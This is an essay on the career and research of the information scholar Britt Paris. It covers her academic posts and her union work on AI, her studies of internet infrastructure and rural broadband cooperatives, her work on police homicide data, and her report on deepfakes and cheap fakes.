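# Britt Paris: career and research from UCLA to Rutgers

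## Education, research posts and fields of study

Britt S. Paris is an information scholar and an associate professor of library and information science at Rutgers University in New Jersey. She studies what Rutgers, in its profile *Britt Paris*, calls "the political economy of information infrastructure", and how it relates to standards of evidence and political action. Information infrastructure includes the cables and software that carry information, and the rules and labour that keep them running. Studying its political economy means asking who owns it, who pays for it and who does the work. Standards of evidence are the tests people apply before they accept a record or a recording as proof. Roughly, she asks who controls the systems that carry information, and how that control affects what other people can prove and then do about it. Her subjects have included plans for a new internet,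 police records, faked video, university course software and, lately, union contracts that deal with artificial intelligence (AI).

### Degrees

Paris earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Missouri in 2007 and a master's in media studies from The New School, a university in New York, in 2014, according to her curriculum vitae (CV) from August 2019 (Paris, 2019). She was already interested in labour in April 2012, when she gave a conference paper at The New School stage of her studies on social networks and "immaterial labor", a theorists' term for work that produces information or culture instead of goods. In the spring of 2014 she taught media history, media criticism and a media lab at Truman State University in Missouri. She then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for a doctorate in information studies.

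Paris also earned certificates in critical theory and digital humanities while working on her doctorate from 2014 to 2018. Her dissertation, *Time Constructs: The Origins of a Future Internet*, examines projects to redesign the rules by which networks move data. Leah Lievrouw, who writes on new media and activism, chaired the committee. Its other members were Geoffrey Bowker, Christopher Kelty and Jonathan Furner.

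Paris's committee suggests where some of her questions came from, though it isn't a reliable guide to her views. Bowker is best known for *Sorting Things Out* (1999), written with Susan Leigh Star, which argues that dull-looking classification schemes, from medical codes to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, have large effects on the lives of the people they sort. Kelty, an anthropologist, studied free-software programmers, who build and maintain the tools their own community depends on. Furner works on the theory of information and how people organise it. Lievrouw and Paris co-wrote a 2020 handbook chapter on information, technology and work.

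During her doctorate, Paris was research coordinator at the Kleinrock Center for Internet Studies, in UCLA's computer science department, in 2017 and 2018. The center is named after Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory sent the first message over the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969.

### Data & Society

In August 2018 Paris became a postdoctoral researcher at Data & Society, a non-profit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data and automation. The researcher danah boyd founded it in 2014. Most of its staff use social science methods and write for journalists and policymakers as much as for other academics.

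Paris joined Data & Society's Media Manipulation Initiative, a team that studied how propagandists, extremists and hoaxers get false or slanted material onto social media and into the news. An early report by Alice Marwick and Rebecca Lewis, published in 2017, described how far-right groups and internet trolls exploited reporters' interest in novelty to push fringe messages into mainstream coverage. Paris worked on video and sound, and according to Data & Society's *Britt Paris*, she investigated the debates over AI-generated recordings, including the ideas about technology that people brought to them.

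Short biographies tend not to distinguish between Paris's successive roles at Data & Society. Her postdoctoral job there lasted one year, to August 2019. From September 2019 she was an "affiliate researcher", a looser connection that she kept alongside a full-time post at Rutgers. Her August 2022 CV still listed the affiliation as current (Paris, 2022). The Nation's author page, *Britt Paris*, also lists her as a Rutgers assistant professor and a Data & Society affiliate. The institute now lists her among its alumni, although its profile of her still gives her old Rutgers rank.

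Data & Society published Paris's best-known work from those years, a report with Joan Donovan on deepfakes and cheap fakes, on 18 September 2019, after she had started at Rutgers. Her August 2019 CV listed it as forthcoming. The report can fairly be called a product of her postdoctoral year, but "published while at Data & Society" applies only to the affiliation.

### Rutgers, AI Now and the AAUP

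Paris joined the Rutgers School of Communication and Information as a tenure-track assistant professor in September 2019, and the university promoted her to associate professor in spring 2025. As of spring 2026, Rutgers also describes her as a fellow with AI Now, a research institute that publishes policy work on AI and sharply criticises the concentration of power in the technology industry. According to the institute, she is currently analysing the language of labour contracts and how unions negotiate over AI.

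That project is closely related to Paris's work in faculty unions. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), founded in 1915, sets widely used standards on academic freedom and tenure and organises faculty unions. Its Rutgers branch, Rutgers AAUP-AFT, bargains with the university over pay and conditions, and Paris sits on the branch's Faculty Executive Council. Her union work dates back to at least April 2021, when The Nation published an article she wrote with two colleagues about the course platform Canvas and noted that she had produced it as a member of the union.

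Nationally, she has led the AAUP's work on AI since at least July 2025. That month Paris and Weinberg (2025), in *Fighting Weaponized AI in Higher Education*, gave her title as chair of the ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions. An ad hoc committee is one that an organisation sets up for a particular problem. This one brought together faculty members, staff and scholars of technology. Its founding assumption, according to AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, was that faculty are best placed to understand and improve the conditions of teaching and learning, including policy on educational technology. (Whether that assumption holds is a fair question, and university managers would presumably answer it differently.)

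Paris's title at the AAUP changed between June and December 2026. In June she was still chair of the ad hoc committee, according to the author note in *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026). On 3 December, Whitford (2026), in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*, introduced her as chair of the AAUP's Committee on Technology and Higher Education, which had released a report on faculty and AI the day before. The AAUP most likely renamed the ad hoc committee or made it permanent, though Whitford does not discuss its history. Paris's rank at Rutgers was unchanged.

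### Information studies and critical informatics

Information studies is an academic field that grew out of librarianship and studies how people make, organise, keep and use information. Its older questions were practical, such as how a library should arrange its books so that a stranger can find one, or what an archive should throw away. With the arrival of computers, these became questions about databases, search engines and social media. From the 1990s, many library schools widened their teaching and began to call themselves information schools, or "iSchools".

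An information school still trains librarians and archivists, usually through a master's degree, and teaches them alongside people who will design software or manage data. Rutgers University's *Select LIS Faculty Research Accomplishments (May 2025-May 2026)* lists a history of digital archives, studies of search-engine autocomplete, work on how children understand AI and a paper on how airline websites classify countries. These varied projects share an interest in how people sort and find information, and in what happens to them when a system sorts badly. Paris's mix of subjects is less unusual in an information school than it would be in a computer science or journalism department.

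Within this field Paris has called herself a critical informatics scholar. Informatics is the study of information systems and the people who use them, and critical informatics examines whose interests the design and use of those systems serve. It draws partly on the social informatics of Rob Kling, who spent decades studying computers in workplaces and found that the same system could have quite different results in different organisations, depending on who had authority there and what they wanted from it.

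Software that flags struggling students illustrates the difference. An ordinary evaluator would check whether the flags are accurate and whether students who get help then do better. A critical informatics researcher would also ask who else receives the data, whether a student or teacher can refuse, and who makes money from the arrangement. Researchers can answer these questions from contracts, privacy policies and interviews, but vendors will rarely raise them in their own evaluations.

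Research that asks whose interests a system serves may start with the answer already settled, and Paris does not claim to be disinterested. Rutgers University's older profile, also titled *Britt Paris*, lists "organizing alternatives to market-driven information systems design" among the themes of her research and teaching, which is a political aim as well as a topic. Tech Policy Press, on its contributor page *Britt Paris*, describes the method of her 2026 book, *Radical Infrastructure*, as historical materialist, meaning that it explains institutions chiefly through ownership and labour, in the tradition of Marx. These commitments don't make any particular finding wrong, but they do affect which questions she picks and which remedies she takes seriously. A reader with different politics will want to look hardest at how she gets from evidence to remedy.

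### Science and technology studies

The Social Science Research Council's *Britt Paris* lists science and technology studies first among the approaches in her work, followed by political economy, cultural studies and social epistemology (the study of how groups come to know things and whom they believe). Science and technology studies is the social and historical study of how scientists and engineers work. Its main contribution to her work is the premise that technical design involves social choices. For example, engineers who write a network protocol, the rules by which computers exchange data, must decide how much each message reveals about its sender. Their decision makes it easier or harder to surveil everyone who later uses the network.

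Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is the classic statement of the idea that technologies can have political qualities. His most famous example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to stop buses, and so to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story, pointing out that the law already barred buses from those parkways and that other roads led to the beach.

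The premise still holds without its best anecdote, but it has to be stated more carefully. A design can favour some people over others whether or not anybody meant it to, and a researcher has to show the effect case by case because examining the object alone is not enough. This matters for Paris's work because its claims are usually about assumptions that designers held without much noticing. Evidence that engineers held those assumptions does not show that the assumptions changed what happened to users, which is harder to establish.

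She has been involved in the field since graduate school. She presented at the annual meeting of its main scholarly association, the Society for Social Studies of Science, in 2016 and 2017, and she and Roderic Crooks organised a panel on time and technology at the September 2019 meeting.

### Teaching

Paris's courses at Rutgers follow the same interests. Her first, in fall 2019, was Gender and Technology, an undergraduate course in the university's information technology programme. She taught it again in spring 2020, when the class moved online partway through the term. She also taught Ethical Decision Making in Information Practices, a master's course for future librarians and other information workers. In 2020 she redesigned it and won approval for a new name, Ethics, Values, and Change. Judging by the titles alone, the new course could go beyond the dilemmas a professional faces to consider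 whether the workplace that produced them should change.

Critical Algorithm Studies, also for master's students, covers the social consequences of automated sorting and ranking. In October 2019, Paris gave a guest lecture on police homicide data at the invitation of Kaitlin Costello, who was then teaching the course. Paris taught it herself in spring 2021. That year she also developed Disinformation Detox, a course on misinformation for undergraduates across the university.

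Paris teaches critical informatics as well as using it in her research. In March 2020 she and her Rutgers colleague Rebecca Reynolds presented the Gender and Technology class at an informatics education conference as a model for designing such courses. A year later she ran a session with six other scholars on the place of critical informatics in information schools. Doctoral students at the school voted her their programme's outstanding faculty member for 2026.

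Paris co-chairs the school's working group on power and inequality in technology and media, which received $1,000 from the school's research council in 2019, the year she arrived. Her other internal grants up to 2022 were $3,800 for a study of library sessions on COVID-19 misinformation, $4,000 for a speaker series and $8,000 for a partnership with the Australian National University on ethical AI. These grants are very small by the standards of computing research, but her work relies mainly on documents, interviews and collaborators' time.

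That work centres on three ideas. Paris uses "infrastructure" to mean physical equipment, such as cables and routers, together with the policy, labour and use that make it work. The politics of evidence is the contest over what counts as proof and who has the standing to say so. Control over technology concerns who decides which systems an institution adopts, on what terms, and whether the people who must work with them get a say.

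## Who designs and owns internet infrastructure

In a 2026 interview with MediaWell, a project of the Social Science Research Council, Paris said that platforms such as Google, X and Meta's Facebook and Instagram are only the most visible part of the internet. People who complain about "the internet" usually mean a few of these platforms. Paris uses "infrastructure" broadly, to include a buried cable, the loan that paid for it, the crew that laid it and the school that relies on it.

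Engineers describe a network as a stack of layers, each of which relies on the one below. When Netflix streams a film to a farmhouse, the bottom layer carries it as pulses of light through glass fibre. The data link layer packages those pulses into units that pass between neighbouring machines. Above it, the Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets of data across many separate networks towards an address. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) then checks that the packets arrive and controls their flow. The application, Netflix, is the top layer. The film also passes through an exchange point, a building where separate networks join. Different companies may own the cable, the building and the application.

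The internet's layers let engineers change one part of the system without rewriting the rest. Paris uses them to organise her case studies, but she argues that the separation holds only in technical practice. Someone who runs a small rural network has to worry about the price of fibre, the rent at the exchange point and whether Netflix works.

### Three replacements for the Internet Protocol

Paris began with IP, in the middle of the stack. In 2010 the National Science Foundation (NSF) called for proposals to improve on it. *Time Constructs* (Paris, 2018) follows three of the resulting projects from spring 2016 to spring 2018. The eXpressive Internet Architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to route data around congestion and to accommodate uses that nobody had yet thought of. MobilityFirst, run from Rutgers before Paris worked there, aimed to keep phones and other moving devices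 connected. The project she knew best, Named Data Networking (NDN), had its main research hub on her own campus, UCLA.

Under NDN, a computer requests each piece of data by name instead of sending the request to a server's address. Suppose ten people in an office watch the same video. Under IP, each computer sends a request to a server's address, and the server sends ten copies. Under NDN, any machine that holds a copy can answer, so a nearby router that kept the first viewer's copy can serve the other nine. Because the copy may come from an unknown machine, the publisher cryptographically signs every piece of the video, and the viewer's computer checks the signature.

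That arrangement affects security and privacy as well as efficiency. A signature protects a viewer against forged data, but a descriptive name may tell every router on the path what the viewer wants to see. At an NDN meeting in Memphis in March 2017, Paris noted that participants prized the security of signed names over values such as privacy or accessibility. The engineers were ranking values in what looked like a technical discussion.

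Paris's main subject was time. All three project teams promised the public a faster internet, and she wanted to know what "faster" meant to the people building it. She collected just over 100 project documents, 30 hours of interviews and the code of applications that ran on the new protocols. Paris does not claim to be a network engineer, so she played what she calls the "helpful idiot" and asked NDN's only application developer to explain why he had written his code as he had.

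### Flume and the problem of "now"

The NDN application she examined most closely was Flume, a videoconferencing program and the subject of her article *Finding time in a future Internet* (2018). Live video is awkward for NDN because each request has to name specific data, and in a live call the next frame doesn't exist yet. The receiving program therefore has to predict the names of the coming frames and request them slightly early. Late requests make the picture lag, and requests sent too far ahead expire. Packets may also arrive out of order, so the developer has to decide how to reorder them and how long to wait for a missing one.

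A conferencing program also has to combine events with different timing. Paris's diagrams of Flume show that uniform and non-uniform timelines are incompatible, then show continuous streams merging with instant events. A camera produces frames at regular intervals, while a typed message arrives whenever somebody presses Enter. To present both as a single conversation, a programmer needs a rule for matching each message to a moment of video. The user's sense of "now" depends on that rule and on a judgement about how much delay people will tolerate.

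Paris sorts her findings from the three projects into three categories. The first is how applications represent time to their users. The second is technical time, which covers code, hardware, protocols, efficiency and latency (the delay before data arrives). The third is speculation about each project's own future, including the public's wishes, rival technologies, competition for funding and the values the engineers hoped to carry forward. She later reworked that material as a journal article. Her analysis draws on earlier scholarship that describes a loop in which personal, social and technical ideas of time influence design, and the finished technology then shapes how people live with time.

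Paris's evidence supports the first half of the loop much better than the second, because the projects were still under construction and the internet still runs on IP. Her framework may also fit NDN best, because she derived it from that project before applying it to the other two, although she used the later interviews to add to it.

Paris had expected the designers to talk about time as subjective, in their own lives or in their users' minds, but on the whole they didn't. I think most readers would find the dissertation more credible for this than if every engineer had confirmed her expectation.

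### From protocols to ownership

Even a better protocol would run over cables that someone owns. Paris, Corinne Cath and Sarah Myers West took up this wider problem in *Radical Infrastructure* (2023), comparing their own earlier studies of how people develop, govern and use the internet. They asked why projects that present themselves as radical or non-hierarchical so often fall short. Cath, an anthropologist of internet governance, also edited *Eaten by the Internet* (2023), a collection to which Paris contributed. Myers West is a researcher at AI Now.

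*Radical infrastructure* recommends treating infrastructure as a political matter, finding other kinds of support for it, and giving up the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. It also urges technical communities to build around "cooperativity, not connectivity". Cooperativity is roughly whether the people on a network run it together, while connectivity is how many people and devices it joins.

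Paris kept the title for her first book, *Radical Infrastructure* (Paris, 2026), which draws on more than eight years of interviews, site visits and policy analysis. It covers the protocol projects, rural cooperatives, city-owned networks and cloud computing, and then fiction. She told MediaWell that she turned to novels, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Three Californias trilogy, because good real examples are scarce. She described even the real examples in her book as at best "socialist negotiations" with an entrenched capitalist system.

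The book's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The design and ownership of a network embody choices, so people could choose differently.
- Much of what goes wrong on platforms begins in deeper layers.
- Users should therefore own and govern as much of the network as they can, even if the result is smaller.

The dissertation bears on the design half of the first premise. For ownership, the evidence comes from the cases.

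### Telephone cooperatives in Missouri

Northeast Missouri Rural Telephone Company, now called NEMR, began in 1952 as a cooperative, a business owned by its customers, to bring telephone service to farming communities. It now sells fibre internet. Paris grew up in the area and went to cooperative meetings with her grandmother. In a 2026 podcast, 404 Media's *The Physical Politics of the Internet with Britt Paris*, she recalled the meetings as long and boring. Members received dividends and argued about how to spend the money they had paid in, for example on extending service to the library or the schools.

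One of their decisions was to run fibre to rural high schools, so that a teacher perhaps 60 miles away could teach several schools at once by video. Pupils, including Paris, earned college credit cheaply or for free. She thought of those classrooms in 2020 while teaching over Zoom from Brooklyn on a connection that kept dropping, and the comparison gave her the idea for the book.

The case shows that different owners can make different investments. Large companies were reluctant to lay expensive fibre for a few scattered customers, but the members wanted the service for themselves and didn't need the same return. Paris is not neutral, since a relative of hers founded a nearby electricity cooperative and her father is a satisfied customer, but she is open about this and her explanation is plausible.

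Even with ownership, the cooperative still depended on other people's decisions. During the pandemic, people moved to the countryside to work remotely, and NEMR struggled to get enough fibre at an affordable price. It also has to connect to the rest of the internet through exchange points, whose owners charge rent. Paris calls these owners the "landlords of the internet", a phrase she borrows from the scholar Dan Greene. She says private equity firms are buying up exchange points, as well as land and infrastructure around the cooperatives.

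### Silicon Holler

Eastern Kentucky offers a better test because more people have written about it. Peoples Rural Telephone Cooperative (PRTC) serves Jackson and Owsley counties from the town of McKee. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported from census data that McKee's median household income was around $18,000, less than a third of the state's. By 2014 the cooperative had connected every home and business in both counties to fibre. According to Benton Institute's *How a small Kentucky town was 10 years ahead of the government*, PRTC spent $50 million on the work, borrowing $45 million from the federal government and supplying the rest itself. The two counties have fewer than 20,000 residents, so the work cost more than $2,500 per resident.

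PRTC was extending its network into several surrounding counties in late 2025, partly with federal help, according to Marketplace's *As government priorities change, a Kentucky nonprofit continues fiber internet buildout* (2025). LEX 18's *Serving Communities Through Connectivity* (2026) reported that it was still in business in June 2026. The network's economic effects are less certain. The chief executive, Keith Gabbard, told Public News Service (2020) that the counties had gained over 1,000 jobs and that unemployment had dropped from 16% to nearly 5%. National unemployment also fell steeply in the 2010s, so the fibre can't have caused the whole drop.

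Paris's chapter on the region is named after "Silicon Holler", a label local politicians invented to attract technology firms as coal jobs disappeared. (A holler is a small Appalachian valley.) Some of the firms that came were cryptocurrency miners, which run computers day and night to earn digital coins and use a great deal of electricity. A few moved into abandoned coal-mine sites, which were cool and remote. Paris sees the same pattern as in the coal years, with outside companies taking what they can and caring little for the community or the land.

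Some later events support Paris's view. The LexingtonKY.news article *Kentucky’s Bitcoin boom falters as crypto mining bust hits coal country* describes a venture in which the partners sued each other, the profits meant for local training never appeared, and the people it briefly employed were out of work again.

But a case in Kentucky suggests that owning a utility doesn't always give customers control over it. Hoptown Chronicle's *In a rural Kentucky county, the roar of a suspected crypto mine* reported on a facility that bought its power from Licking Valley RECC, a small electricity cooperative owned by its customers. The facility used far more power than the next largest customer, a prison that draws about one megawatt. The cooperative sympathised with neighbours over the noise, but state law required it to supply the facility.

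Any protection customers got came from regulators. Paris told MediaWell that crypto-mining companies, with support from both parties, drive up energy and internet costs. Kentucky's Public Service Commission let a private utility, Kentucky Power, give one mining company $2.5 million in discounts, but it also made the company pay for all the extra capacity it needed and post bonds in case it closed, according to Earthjustice's *Kentucky Utility Regulators Move to Protect Kentucky Power Customers*. Earthjustice's *Kentucky Rejects Controversial Subsidies for Cryptomining Company* reports that the state refused a subsidy in another case. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that campaigns against such deals, so it had no reason to flatter the regulators. Paris includes policy in her definition of infrastructure, and these cases suggest that policy may matter as much as ownership.

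### City networks and the limits of the rural model

More than 100 rural cooperatives are now laying fibre, but their coverage is uneven. They cover 82% of North Dakota's land, while Nevada has only one cooperative, according to Benton Institute's *The co-ops that electrified Depression-era farms are now building rural internet*. In the states that have them, they tend to serve the whitest communities, which seriously limits a model that Paris recommends partly on grounds of racial and economic justice. This pattern is mostly an accident of history, since the cooperatives grew out of telephone and electricity services founded from the 1930s onwards, but a town without one would have to start from nothing.

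Cities face a different obstacle because a cable company usually serves them already. Campaigners often ask the city to build a network. Paris accuses Comcast and other powerful companies of running expensive smear campaigns against these efforts and suing to stop them. She also found that residents sometimes wanted public internet more as part of a fight over health, the environment or racial justice than for its own sake.

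Corporate opposition stops some city networks from being built, and the financial results of the rest vary a lot. Chattanooga, Tennessee, has run a successful fibre network through its city-owned electricity company since 2010, with the help of a large federal grant. Provo, Utah, sold its network to Google for one dollar in 2013, and residents went on paying off the construction debt.

Smaller projects avoid that kind of financial risk but reach fewer people. Philly Community Wireless, a volunteer network in Philadelphia, began in the summer of 2020 with a university grant and student interns, according to the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *New Publication Details Cooperative Broadband and Community-Supported Infrastructure* (2026). It aimed to teach technical skills and build community autonomy as well as get people online, which is close to what Paris means by cooperativity.

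### Platforms, scale and data centres

The weakest part of the book's argument is the link it draws between problems on platforms and the cables beneath them. Paris told MediaWell that what people see at the application layer is "a symptom" of things happening elsewhere in the stack. This is convincing for price and access, since exchange-point rents raise a rural provider's costs and some of those costs reach the companies that run applications. It is much less convincing for misinformation or surveillance. A NEMR customer who opens Facebook gets the same ranking system and advertising as a Comcast customer, and changing who owns the fibre would not change either of them.

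Paris's reply, pieced together from her interviews, seems to be that the same profit motive operates at every layer and took hold in the deeper ones long ago. That may be true, but a shared cause doesn't mean that one layer causes problems in another. She also wants cooperatives to run the application layer, which suggests that she doesn't expect better ownership of the cables to be enough.

Based on these cases, Paris questions the assumption that bigger technology is better. She prefers local projects that start from a community's needs, and some of these projects may require less data collection and less constant connection. The cooperatives partly support this view. They govern themselves locally, but that local control depended on very large institutions elsewhere. Their members joined to reach a global network, and PRTC built its part of that network with $45 million in federal loans.

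Since finishing the book, Paris has followed the opposition to the data centres that run cloud services and AI. She wrote her chapter on the cloud just before the building boom and thinks later events have supported it. She says people put up with warehouses and cloud companies' nuclear energy plans but are fighting data centres because they can see their electricity bills rise. She finds the opposition "wonderful to see", particularly because it crosses political lines. On the 404 Media podcast, she named cancelled contracts and proposed moratoriums among her reasons for hope. The host brought up Ypsilanti, Michigan, where a local vote had imposed a year-long moratorium on supplying water to a proposed $1.2 billion facility.

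These campaigns fit Paris's claim that ordinary people can understand infrastructure and act on it. So far, though, they have mostly tried to block projects, and turning away a data centre doesn't give a town its own cloud service. Poorer places may also find it harder to refuse. In eastern Kentucky, after the crypto bust, development officials have begun discussing whether the region's substations and skilled welders might attract AI data centres, while some residents who remember the coal companies expect to be exploited again.

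## What makes data and recordings count as evidence

Like a network, a government database has designers and owners whose choices affect what other people can prove with it. Paris calls this problem the politics of evidence. She began working on it in 2014 with police records and later moved on to faked video. Speaking to journalists in Philadelphia, in *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, Paris (2018) broke the idea into practical questions: what counts as evidence and in what settings, who collects the data, and whose knowledge people value or discount. These questions are most pressing when an institution keeps the records that outsiders need to judge it.

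### Counting police killings in Los Angeles County

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. Reporters looked for a reliable national count of people killed by police and found that none existed. Paris and four other UCLA doctoral students, Morgan Currie, Irene Pasquetto, Jennifer Pierre and Ashley Sands, decided to see what records existed for Los Angeles County. The curator of Fatal Encounters, a database built from reports by the public, had said that the county's records were the best of any American metropolitan area.

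In *The Police Officer Involved Homicides Database Project* (2015), Currie, Paris and colleagues identified seven relevant databases. Government bodies ran five of them, including the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report. The other two were Fatal Encounters and the Los Angeles Times's Homicide Report. The students had hoped to combine the data in one file, but the agencies coded their cases differently and often didn't explain the codes, so the students settled for separate files.

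For 2012, the FBI listed 33 police killings in the county and the Los Angeles Times listed 39. The students planned to find the six missing cases, assuming that the lists otherwise matched, but two lists can have similar totals and still include different deaths.

On 14 February 2015, about 50 people came to UCLA to check records of police killings. After four hours, the group comparing FBI and newspaper records judged that about half the entries were inconsistent, according to the Daily Bruin's *‘Hackathon on Police Brutality Data’ shows inconsistency in reports* (2015). The lists differed on victims' ages and on the dates and places of killings. Another group searched Facebook and Twitter and said it had found some unreported deaths. The volunteers' work wasn't an audit, but typing errors seem unlikely to explain a mismatch that large.

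The disagreement also had several more mundane causes. Police forces sent reports to the FBI voluntarily, the FBI's figures covered only killings that authorities had ruled justified, and in 2015 its latest data were three years old. The newspaper used coroner's records, which define homicide broadly. The Los Angeles Times' *A story for every victim* gives an example for homicides of all kinds. In the city of Los Angeles in 2013, the paper counted 262 and the FBI received reports of 251, a difference that could arise without dishonesty on either side.

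Later research gives better grounds for suspicion. Police killings are less likely to appear in official sources where a sheriff's department oversees the coroner or medical examiner, according to USC Dornsife's *New public database offers fresh insight on officer-involved homicides, nationally and locally*. This is roughly what one would expect if Paris is right, although counties with that arrangement may differ in other ways that affect reporting. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center found that the federal figures are incomplete both because some departments report nothing and because others leave incidents out.

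A year after the UCLA event, Currie, Paris and colleagues (2016) published a fuller analysis, *The conundrum of police officer-involved homicides*. They examined four of the Los Angeles data sets, asking what their terms meant, how detailed they were, what scale they covered and how open their makers were about methods. They concluded that such data are a rhetorical tool that can make official assumptions look like facts. Residents could also use the data to hold officials to account. The team called the UCLA event a "counter data action", and counter-data has come to mean data that outsiders collect or rework to challenge an institution's own record.

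Counter-data may still depend on some official source. Kim McGill of the Youth Justice Coalition, a Los Angeles group that campaigns against police violence, brought the group's report *Don't Shoot to Kill* (2014) to the event. The group had merged two activists' lists, checked them against data from the county coroner rather than the police, and added details from newspapers and television.

### Second thoughts about the project

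In *Getting Ourselves Together* (2021), Pierre, Crooks and colleagues, including Paris, looked back on the project and found a good deal wrong with it. Local organisers had already been going door to door in neighbourhoods where police violence had occurred, collecting residents' accounts and publishing them as PDFs. Two of the groups at the event did not want to improve police data, because they wanted to abolish policing and didn't expect reform to help the people police targeted most. The academics had concentrated on the government's figures and so had in effect treated the residents' accounts as less valuable. They also regretted using the term "officer-involved homicide" in the project's name, because it obscures who killed whom and, as they later learned, was coined by the Los Angeles Police Department.

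The authors use the term "epistemic burden" for the work that researchers create for residents by asking them to explain or prove their own mistreatment. In March 2020 an organiser from a group that had attended the event told student interviewers that academics had won grants for this kind of research and "completely wiped away" years of work by victims' families.

The self-criticism is unusually frank, and it won a best paper award at a major computing conference, but it may go too far. The organiser's group had successfully lobbied California to open police reports on these killings to public requests. Its volunteers were copying those reports into a database of their own. Official records evidently mattered to these families, who wanted credit for the work and wanted the victims' names kept with the data. Testimony also can't do every job. It can establish how one person died, but somebody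 has to count deaths to show whether police are killing more people than before. (California published its first statewide figures on police use of force for 2016. They recorded 157 fatal encounters, 55 of them involving police in Los Angeles County, LAist reported.)

Records can also disappear. In early 2017, as the Trump administration took office, volunteers copied federal climate and environmental data in case officials removed it. Paris, Currie and Joan Donovan studied these data rescues as a form of activism in a chapter and an article, which Paris's 2022 CV dates to 2018 and 2019. Rescuers also have to document where each file came from, or a sceptic can later dismiss the copy as a forgery.

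### From police data to video

In October 2016 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said Americans had "no idea" how often police used unnecessary force. The UCLA team replied, in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Bad Data*, that the stream of videos of fatal encounters, from Eric Garner's death in 2014 to Philando Castile's in 2016, proved otherwise. The reply was weak because Comey was talking about frequency, while a video may prove only that a particular killing happened. Paris's next project made it harder to treat even one video as proof that needs no explanation.

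She did that work at Data & Society with Donovan, a sociologist who studies how online groups manipulate the media. Donovan was leading the institute's research on that subject when Paris arrived in 2018. Donovan later directed a research project at Harvard's Shorenstein Center and joined the journalism faculty at Boston University in 2023.

By December 2018 Paris had collected 50 examples of manipulated video. She told the journalists in Philadelphia about the 1991 recording of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. At the officers' trial the defence played the tape in slow motion, which made King's involuntary movements look like attempts to get up. Lawyers asked the officers at each point whether he was obeying the order to stay down. A juror said afterwards that the slowed tape had "made all the difference". That jury convicted none of the officers. A year later a federal jury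 saw the tape, also heard King testify, and convicted two of the four.

### The slowed Pelosi video

Paris and Donovan presented their idea to a general audience in a June 2019 Slate article, "Beware the Cheapfakes". Their main point, according to an extract in ArtsJournal's *Worried About DeepFakes?* (2019), was that the panic over AI had distracted people from fakes anyone could make by speeding up, slowing down or cutting a recording with free software.

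They had a recent example in a video that began to circulate on Facebook on 23 May, in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. According to an analysis by The Washington Post, somebody had slowed a real speech to about 75% of its original speed, which makes every pause about a third longer. Slowing the recording also lowers the voice by about five semitones, which would reveal the edit, so the editor appears to have raised the pitch again. Both changes can be made without AI or much skill.

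The Pelosi video still spread widely. Rudy Giuliani, then President Trump's lawyer, tweeted a copy, and Good Morning America reported that one version on Facebook had passed 2.5 million views. Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) point out in *About That Pelosi Video* that the Post had published a warning hours before Giuliani's tweet. YouTube removed the video, while Facebook left it up, showed it to fewer people and attached a mild note from fact-checkers. News coverage may have helped it spread, since a Twitter co-founder said only 300 people on that site had watched it before outlets began reporting on it.

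Paris and Donovan's full report, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), followed in September and arranged manipulated recordings on a spectrum. Deepfakes, which use machine learning to alter or generate faces and bodies, are on the left. Further right, the techniques get simpler and more people can use them. They include face swaps in ordinary editing software, speed changes like the one in the Pelosi video, and lookalikes. Real footage with a false label is at the far right. In rural India, for example, people shared a falsely described video as proof that strangers were kidnapping children, and violence followed. Forensic software is of little use on such footage because, as Paris and Donovan put it, "there are no pixels out of order".

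### Who coined "cheap fake"?

On its web page for the report, Data & Society credits Paris and Donovan with coining the term, but others used it in print first. Chesney and colleagues put "cheapfakes" in their headline on 29 May 2019, about two weeks before the Slate article, and wrote that people "now sometimes" called such videos cheapfakes or shallowfakes. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps activists use video to expose abuses, had talked about "shallowfakes" at a conference that March. MIT Technology Review reported his definition, which covered videos people had "simply relabeled and re-uploaded" as well as edited ones. Adams (2019) was using "dumbfakes" by July.

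Paris or Donovan may have used the word "cheapfake" in conversation earlier, but it is safer to say that they defined it, used it in a larger argument and established it. Computer scientists soon adopted it. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (2022) uses it for any manipulation made without deep learning.

### Recordings, experts and remedies

The spectrum serves an argument about power. The argument begins with the premise that a recording becomes evidence only when somebody says where it came from and what it shows, and other people accept that person's word. People distrusted photographs when judges first admitted them in the 1850s, and preferred witnesses and written records, according to *AI can't protect us from deepfakes, argues new report*, a news story reposted by the Information Professionals Association. The King trials also support the premise, since two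 juries saw the same tape and reached different verdicts.

A summary of *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* makes the stronger claim that "truth is socially, politically, and culturally determined". The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong. The Pelosi video was fake because she didn't speak at that speed, whatever anyone believed. If truth depended on acceptance, a false label would become true once enough people accepted it. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people need help to interpret recordings and often disagree about whose help to trust.

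The Pelosi and Indian videos also show that simple methods can deceive. Paris and Donovan argue that each new medium creates a demand for experts who can interpret it, and that those experts gain influence over what courts and the public accept. If the experts work for powerful people, those people benefit. In the King trial, the defence had the money and standing to present slow motion as analysis, while an anonymous editor who did much the same thing to the Pelosi video was seen as having made a fake.

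The worry is reasonable, but what it describes doesn't always happen. Gregory's organisation has plenty of expertise in video and uses it on behalf of people whom governments abuse. Fact-checkers are also experts, and in May 2019 they contradicted the president's lawyer.

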